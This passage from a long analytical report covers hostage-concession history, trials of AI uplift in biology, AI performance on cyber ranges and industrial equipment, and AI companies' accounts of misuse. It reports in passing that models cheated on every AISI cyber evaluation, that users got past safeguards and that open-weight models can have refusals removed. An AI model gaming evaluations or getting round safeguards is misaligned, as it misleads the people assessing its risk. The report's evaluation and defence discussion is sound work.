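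Sharing a decision among several people makes it harder to force. Suppose releasing a prisoner takes three signatures, and a blackmailer has a 20% chance of frightening each signatory into agreeing. If the chances are independent, the blackmailer gets all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and any of the three might call the police. Similarly, Schelling observed that the bombing of London in 1940 might have terrified individual Londoners into fleeing, but that fear of a few casualties would not decide Churchill's policy. The protection is much weaker when one threat affects everyone at once, as in Costa Rica, where the whole government was under pressure.

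A government that can't concede may also leave a hostage to die. In 1970 Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American police adviser, and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. The United States urged Uruguay to do everything it could to save him, including negotiating, but the Uruguayan government feared that releasing the prisoners would provoke a military coup. The Tupamaros killed Mitrione after ten days. Constraints on officials deter kidnappers only if the kidnappers know about them beforehand and want the concession more than the publicity.

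Policies of refusing all concessions have the same weakness, and hostage-takers also have to believe them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon, and kidnappers there seized more people even as they released some. No-concessions policies bind governments but usually leave families and companies free to pay. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. This matters for extortion with AI because the victims in Anthropic's case included hospitals and religious institutions, each of which had to decide alone, and probably in private, whether to pay. A criminal who can threaten hundreds of such organisations with little effort can succeed even if no government gives in.

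Jenkins's finding about arrests may therefore be the most useful here. Police in Europe and the United States shut down Hive in January 2023, eight months after its attack on Costa Rica. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the August 2025 campaign and passed technical evidence to the authorities, but only after the attacker had reached at least 17 organisations.

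## Experiments on whether AI helps people with dangerous biology and chemistry

Aum Shinrikyo's biologists lacked practical skill, and the historical record can't show whether AI would have made up for it. Experiments with people can test this more directly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) explains that governments can restrict the rare materials needed for a nuclear weapon, but biological threats start from things that are common in nature, so the difficulty of laboratory work is one of the main barriers for a novice.

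### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to a group with AI or a comparison group with only the ordinary internet. If people could choose, the most motivated might all choose AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether AI or motivation had made the difference. The comparison group can still use search engines, textbooks and videos, so any gap between the groups shows what AI adds to those.

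Because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, some trials use harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and others ask for a written plan that nobody will carry out.

Researchers should also decide what counts as success before they see results. If AI made no difference but they tested 20 independent measures at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one would appear to show an effect by luck is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Choosing one main measure in advance avoids this.

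### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues), released in February 2026, reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) For eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

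Each participant worked alone on five harmless tasks that required skills used in virology. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI. The main measure of success was completing all three of the tasks that made up a core sequence.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
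| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed one intermediate task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Same task, counting only people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time. The result is no evidence that AI helped anyone finish. It is also only weak evidence that AI didn't help, because just nine people finished in all, and two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead.

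Hong and colleagues estimated that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (the risk ratio), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, that interval corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with it. The data are therefore consistent with AI greatly reducing success, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the results don't rule out the effect the trial was designed to find. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Amodei's estimate of a doubling or tripling came from different measurements. A doubling would also be compatible with these results, but a tripling lies just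 outside the interval.

The intermediate task gives some reason to think AI helped. More people completed it with AI, and they finished about six days sooner. But the researchers examined four tasks separately, and if the tasks were independent, luck alone would produce at least one result this strong about 22% of the time (1 − 0.941⁴). The lower P value of 0.025 comes from an analysis that excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, which weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

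Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps aren't independent. Only people who got past the early ones could reach the later ones. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. AI probably gave these novices some help, especially in getting started, but the trial can't show whether that help would eventually have led more of them to finish.

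The participants seem to have noticed AI's limits. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why novices did much better on a computer

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), scoring over 17% compared with about 5%. Four of the tests had scores from experts who used the internet without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

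The novices with AI still got roughly four out of five answers wrong. That matters little in an exam where experts also struggle, but a wrong answer in a laboratory can delay work by weeks.

The two studies conflict only if novices fail in the laboratory mainly because they lack correct answers. Suppose a task needs both a sound plan and practical skill, and that with eight weeks and the internet, 60% of novices find a sound plan and 10% of those carry it out, so 6% succeed. If AI raises the first figure to 90% but doesn't change the second, 9% succeed. AI has helped, but a trial with 153 people would probably miss the difference. Time may matter as well, since someone with a few hours gains more from an instant explanation than someone with eight weeks to watch videos and try again.

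Novices also struggle to use models well. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were not clearly more likely to complete the intermediate task. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer, whereas a specialist can challenge the answer and ask again.

Scores on knowledge tests are a poor guide to success in a laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1% (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on this test, but the novices who used them still mostly failed.

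Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the nonprofit that introduced the test, suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because they can't hold so many scattered details in mind without years of experience. A model can hold them, so it might already supply part of what people learn by doing. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that the barrier of tacit knowledge is overstated, but their own review, from September 2026, concludes that AI uplift so far mainly affects digital tasks.

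However, the review describes an AI system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments, which suggests that AI can help with physical work when the user has some training. In chemistry, the 2022 toxic-compound experiment that Bergen cites produced results only on a computer.

### How large a difference has to be

The first trials tested whether AI helped people write attack plans. Chan and colleagues describe a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI, and OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. Researchers running newer trials have had to address the harder question of how much uplift should cause concern.

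In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues proposed a definition in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The team, mostly from Amazon, tested an unreleased model with 527 non-specialists, who wrote plans for fictional attacks. One group used AI from the start, another never used it, and a third wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

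Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material if the improvement is statistically significant, is at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appears on the same measure in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Revising with AI improved some operational parts of the chemical plans but not the technical parts, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. Amazon added safeguards aimed at the radiological problem, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

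Fixing a standard in advance is an improvement because it stops a developer from deciding afterwards that an awkward result is too small to matter. But a tenth of the scale is a strange test for rare disasters. On a probability scale, that threshold is ten percentage points. If AI raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 2% to 8%, the chance would quadruple, but the rise wouldn't count as material.

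In one set of ratings, specialists gave biological plans made with AI an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, so the ten-point rise needed to meet the standard was impossible on that measure. The plans could still have met the standard on another measure, such as accuracy, but they didn't. The result is therefore reassuring about the general quality of the plans, but much less so about small chances of a very large attack.

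In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a smaller trial. Reflection AI was about to release the open-weight model Beam and wanted to know whether it would help a novice more than Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project. They did no laboratory work.

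Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's 56 points made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial can't establish this because it had no group without AI. The results suggest that most novices can't get a usable plan out of either model in an afternoon.

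A hostile group needs only one capable member, so the best scores, such as the 56, matter more than the medians. Trials of this size measure the best scores badly. If one novice in ten could score 56 or higher with Beam, a trial group of ten would still include no such person about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Refusals may also have lowered Beam's scores. On a separate test, the model refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests. If refusals explain the low scores, the scores are less reassuring, because anyone can alter an open-weight model to stop it refusing.

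### What developers have found with trained biologists

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial for only Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and the group with AI used a model without its safeguards.

By April 2026, Anthropic was testing people with more training. It asked biologists who had PhDs but no background in weapons to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task in 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

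| AI used | Participants | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | None (5 automated runs) | 4.0 |

The biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and even the best had two critical errors. We can also learn little from groups this small. In the table, for example, people seem to have done worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because a few individuals skewed the results, or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

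In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe on paper. Graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. However, specialists working with the model could usually produce a largely feasible scenario. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have.

Developers also ask experts to seek dangerous help from a model and then rate what they get. On Anthropic's scale, 0 means the model adds nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it is like consulting a world-leading one. The median in April was 2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports the same median among biology experts. No expert has yet given one of the company's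 models a 4.

The chemists disagreed much more. Two compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable expert, and a third rated it 0. With three reviewers so far apart, the result depends heavily on which chemists the company invited.

The September card also describes a defensive exercise that is relevant to Aum's problem. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant-disease specialists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the others', and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

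Aum's Seiichi Endo lacked this kind of breadth. But the participants in the exercise already had doctorates, and no comparison team worked without AI. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried the errors into their later work. This fits the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help a trained person working outside their own field more than it helps a beginner.

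Based on this evidence, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, though it admits this is hard to establish with full confidence. It doesn't think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June, the company had already judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

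MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that the conclusion about new weapons depends mostly on people's reports that the model lacks good judgement and original ideas. This is a fair concern, because such reports are subjective and the company that commissions them also wants to release the model. But automated tests can't replace these reports, because models now pass several of the tests and no one knows what a pass means in a laboratory.

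OpenAI has acknowledged acting on incomplete evidence when it rates biological and chemical risk, so a "High" rating doesn't mean that novices have succeeded with the product's help. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card rated that product High although the company had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) also treats all three models in that family as High. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the strongest of them beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge tests.

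### How far the results apply to a hostile group

The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because people are also getting better at using AI. Newer models can certainly provide more information, but the older ones already outscored experts on tests, and few novices who used them completed the core sequence. Only another laboratory trial can show whether more novices would now succeed with AI help. Reflection AI says it has begun trials of this kind for more capable models, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill.

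Trials measure different things depending on whether the model's safeguards are on. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, and Anthropic removed safeguards for its expert reviews and the trials with Mythos Preview. Their results show what a model could do for someone with an unprotected copy, but an ordinary customer may get far less help. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched that model with almost all biology questions blocked. Safeguards vary a great deal, however. In the computer study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite their safeguards.

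The results could be too high or too low because participants' motivation may differ from that of real attackers. A committed attacker might work nights for a year, while a disturbed loner might give up sooner than a paid participant. Hong and colleagues paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and forbade them to study the tasks at home. Even so, 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most people who did the written tasks were paid by the hour with no reward for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist.

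People with some scientific training may be a greater concern than novices. Chan and colleagues think that someone with basic university training could gain more from AI than a beginner, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were also more concerned about sophisticated attackers. A trial that finds no effect among novices can't rule out an effect among people who already have some of the necessary skills, and those people need less help to become dangerous.

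A group with a good plan would still have much to do before it had a working weapon. The novices in the laboratory trial were given equipment and materials, and they did separate tasks, some of them simplified, which they never combined into one project. A hostile group would have to obtain everything itself, stay hidden, and get every stage to work in turn.

How much a better plan would help such a group depends on how good its plan would have been without AI. If a project has five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole project succeeds about 3.1% of the time. If AI made the planning stage certain to succeed, that would double to about 6.3%. But if planning already succeeded 90% of the time, perfect advice would raise the total only from about 5.6% to 6.3%. Nobody has published reliable figures for the stages of a real project, so a fourfold gain on a computer test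 can't be converted into a change in the risk of an attack. Anthropic made a similar point about its protocol trial, noting that the work would remain difficult for experts even with a perfect protocol.

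## Tests of AI systems on simulated infrastructure

Researchers can let an attack run to its end on a cyber range, which is a simulated network, unlike in a biology trial. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) explains that experts build a sequence of weaknesses into the network. The AI starts with access to the network and then works without human help.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the two best-known ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other simulates a 7-step attack on a power plant's control system.

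Testers count how many steps a model completes on average and how many attempts reach the end. The number of completed attempts can rise sharply when the model has improved only slightly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each one 96.3% of the time would finish about 30% of its attempts (0.963³²). At 98.4% per step, it would finish about 60%.

Scores also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that multiplying the computing budget by a given factor raised scores by roughly the same amount each time, with no sign of levelling off. AISI normally stops a run on these two ranges at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so someone willing to pay for more might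 get further.

### Results in 2026

| Reported | Model | Range | Attempts finished | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Company | None | 16 of 32 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Company | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Company | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Company | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Power plant | 3 of 10 | Not given |
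| July | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Company | 1 of 10 | 17 of 32 |
| July | Strongest US models | Company | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 of 32 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Not given |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | All |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | All |

No model had finished the company range before April, when AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed it three times. That version failed on the power-plant range, but it got stuck in the part that simulates ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability with industrial systems.

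Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports two completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports three. The difference hardly matters, because ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Even the rise from three completions to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be due to chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three completions would occur about a quarter of the time. The newer version's three completions of the power-plant range are better evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before.

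By July, the strongest American models were finishing the company range in most attempts, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had finished it once. Moonshot later released the model's weights, as TechInformed confirms. Anyone with a copy of the weights can disable the model's safeguards, as AISI does when it tests American companies' models. Ordinary customers of those companies can't do this.

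AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI had not yet tested Kimi K3 at that point. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to that of Opus 4.6, a model from February, which suggests a lag of about five months. Its one completion came about three months after Mythos Preview's first.

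AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. Models therefore can't assume that a way through exists, as they could on a range designed to be beaten. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's newest models solved the range in every completed run. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

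Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence than three out of ten. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that an error in the set-up had given the model a head start.

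Tests by other organisations also show rapid improvement, though with lower scores. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, completed 16.1% of the tasks that involved breaking into web applications and 31.7% of those that involved spreading through a network. When the researchers gave it more specific hints, the figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. A knowledgeable person could therefore still add a lot, as researchers also found in the biology trials.

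The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate in long, multi-stage scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On tasks using real software and hardware, with no planted flaws, the number solved rose from 34 to 86 out of 226. Neither model solved any task in the hardest category, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

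In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity, because it can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. But Irregular's results suggest that it still can't do this to the very best protected systems.

### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

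AISI also measures progress by the length of the longest tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the task length models could handle was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, equivalent to almost sixfold growth a year.

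Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. By then, its test had almost no tasks left that were hard for the best models. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI had timed only a few people on these long tasks, so its estimates of their difficulty are also rough.

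The trend before these two models is fairly well supported. AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's separate tests of general software work gave 4.2 months. But the task lengths are for tasks like those in AISI's collection. A 12-hour task in a simulation with no active defenders may be much easier than 12 hours of work in a network where someone is looking for intruders.

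AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations, which is one reason for caution about all these scores. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut may look more capable than it is, unless the testers notice. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on many tests. The similar results were a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it is more worrying if two companies have such capable models than if only one does.

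### Laboratory tests on industrial equipment

In autumn 2026, three companies that sell security products or services published tests closer to the machinery. The tests differed greatly in how much of the work people did.

| Company | What the AI did | Human help | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forescout | Adapted a known attack program to another industrial controller | Significant expert guidance | Worked after 8 hours 32 minutes, for $535.74 |
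| Booz Allen Hamilton | Pursued objectives in an isolated industrial laboratory | Staff set up eight scenarios | Met every objective |
| Frenos | Wrote attack plans without carrying them out | Researchers supplied information about targets | Three of ten models succeeded about 90% of the time |

When Forescout's experts used an AI model to port an exploit for a programmable logic controller (PLC), they had to steer it away from dead ends and false leads (Woollacott, 2026, *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*). Water utilities use such controllers (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). The work ended by ruining the device (Kovacs, 2026, *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*), which would be a failure for a spy but might not matter to a saboteur. We don't know how long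 the same experts would have taken without AI, so the test can't measure how much it helped them.

Booz Allen, a large American consulting firm, reported that AI agents worked much more independently in its laboratory. They got from the edge of a network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes and moved physical equipment within minutes, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). This is more direct evidence about sabotage than any test on a company network, though moving equipment is far from causing lasting damage.

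Frenos tested only planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos researchers ran 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90% of the time, but three others that Frenos also considered among the most advanced succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. The strongest foreign open-weight model succeeded 36% of the time, and the strongest American open-weight model 5%. Some of the models may have refused to help, but outsiders can't check because Frenos didn't name any of them. A plan that looks complete on paper may also fail at a real plant.

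### What the simulations leave out

AISI's two original ranges have no staff trying to stop the attack, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has stronger protections, but according to Thesis9 no security team was watching it either. A real attacker may get only one chance, because staff who notice an intruder can cut off the intruder's access and look for others.

Detection could greatly reduce an attacker's success rate. Suppose that each step of a 32-step attack has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops it. Even an attacker who never made a mistake would finish only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 1% chance per step, the figure would be about 72%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how an AI system with a perfect score on an undefended range could still fail often on a defended network. Good monitoring also protects one organisation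 better than it protects a country, because an attacker who tried 100 similar networks at the 19% rate would still get through about 19 of them.

Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues built included traps and active defences, and the AI systems often fell into the traps or left warning signs. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%, while its other scores rose. If that pattern holds, monitoring will stay useful for longer than defences that only slow an attacker down. But Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore networks without necessarily setting off alerts.

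Industrial sites have physical safeguards that company networks lack. A boiler's relief valve, for example, can open when the pressure gets too high, whatever the boiler's computer is doing. If a model reaches the controls of a simulated plant, that doesn't show it could defeat such safeguards, let alone keep a city without power for days.

Real plants also differ in ways that a single range can't represent. Two water companies may own the same pump but connect it differently, and their operators may know things about it that no manual contains. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky reviewed for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and the difference was whether the attackers understood it well enough to break it.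 AI could supply general engineering knowledge, but it would have more trouble with the peculiarities of one plant unless it could find the plant's own records.

These omissions mostly make the tests easier than real attacks, but the tests could also understate what a hostile group could do with AI, for two reasons. The AI usually worked alone, whereas a hostile group could combine it with a skilled person. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, also told Sabin that the models could have done better with a better set-up than the fairly simple one his company used.

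### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a test version of its research platform for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real ones. GPT-6 Astra discovered previously unknown flaws, which Irregular is reporting to the organisations concerned. Defenders can also give a model full plans of their network and repeat the search after every change. When a software maker fixes a flaw, the fix protects every customer who installs it.

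How much restricting access helps defenders depends on how long other developers take to catch up. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access to only about 40 organisations and estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. AISI published its GPT-5.5 results about three weeks later. Axios notes that OpenAI also restricted its most capable version to vetted defenders, so the abilities had reached a second company but not the public. The time open-weight models take to catch up is a better measure of the defenders' head start.

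If that time is five months and organisations install repairs once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year, only about 42% would have installed them before attackers had an equally capable open model. A cloud company that updates its software daily would install them in time, but utilities often would not, because updating industrial systems can interrupt essential services and many operators are short of staff and money.

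Defenders also have to react faster once an attack starts. In research for a product that simulates AI attackers, Booz Allen found that a conventional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to a manager's approval, while the automated attack took control of the network in six minutes. Letting software respond without approval would save most of that time. But at a water plant, a false alarm could then shut off the supply.

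Booz Allen also claims that its countermeasures against AI cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95% in testing, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. The company sells such products, so it benefits if people believe both that AI can carry out intrusions unaided and that its countermeasures work. Even if the figure is right, an attacker who used AI to reach 20 times as many targets would have about as many successes as before a 95% cut (20 × 0.05 = 1). Organisations that installed the countermeasures would still be far safer, and most of the successful attacks would hit those that hadn't.

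Large technology companies have the staff to act on what these models find, and therefore probably gain at least as much from them as their attackers do, while small utilities probably gain less than their attackers. By October, the White House, AI companies and security organisations had all started schemes to lower the cost of protecting critical infrastructure. But a free search for flaws would help a water system with two operators only if someone also had time to fix them.

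## What AI companies and field researchers have seen hostile groups do

The best evidence on whether real hostile groups use AI, and what they gain from it, comes from AI companies' records of their own users and from interviews with former members of such groups. Studies of volunteers and simulated networks can't show either of these things.

The most detailed company account is the September 2026 edition of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, in which Anthropic describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and rival developers' copying of its models. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and writes that they "aren't typical misuse", so they show what some people have managed to do with AI but can't be used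 to estimate how many people try.

### Cybercrime carried out by AI agents

In most of the cyber operations, AI agents carried out the work instead of just answering questions. People chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. The extortion campaign of August 2025 was an early example. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that worked similarly, and the company has since found this approach among every class of attacker it investigated.

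| Who used the AI | Reported targets | Examples of what they took |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Over 300,000 national identity records from one government authority |
| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data and citizens' records |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang | Companies in several industries | Data on about 200 client organisations of one software provider |
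| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

Some of these break-ins took only two or three hours, and Anthropic believes that a year earlier each campaign would have required many skilled operators. The cases don't fully support its conclusion that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, and Anthropic links the Russian-speaking spies to a well-known espionage group. AI seems to have let people with some skill attack many more targets, which is a serious change, but Anthropic doesn't compare their results with what they could have done without AI.

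These attackers mostly wanted information or money. The case closest to sabotage was at an energy company, where the intruders claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. The federal advisory on industrial controllers is still the stronger evidence on AI and physical sabotage.

### A weapons group in Yemen and five biology projects

Six of Anthropic's cases concern conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of other missiles. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Karnofsky imagined this kind of parallel labour on a much larger scale.

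Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever deployed a working weapon.

The people in these weapons cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. In Yemen, AI filled a gap in a team that could do much of the rest itself, so the case is weak evidence about what novices could do with AI. The case does suggest that AI could shorten the time between a failed test and the next attempt if it explains the failure correctly, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the explanation was correct.

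The five biological cases are much harder to interpret. All involved working scientists, some in state-supported programmes, and one project was meant for a military research institute. Anthropic thinks the work could help develop biological weapons, but similar work can also lead to medicines and vaccines, and the company does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

In one case Claude drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, while a team of scientists might spend weeks on one. But a successful application only brings in the money to start the laboratory work, which would take about as long as before.

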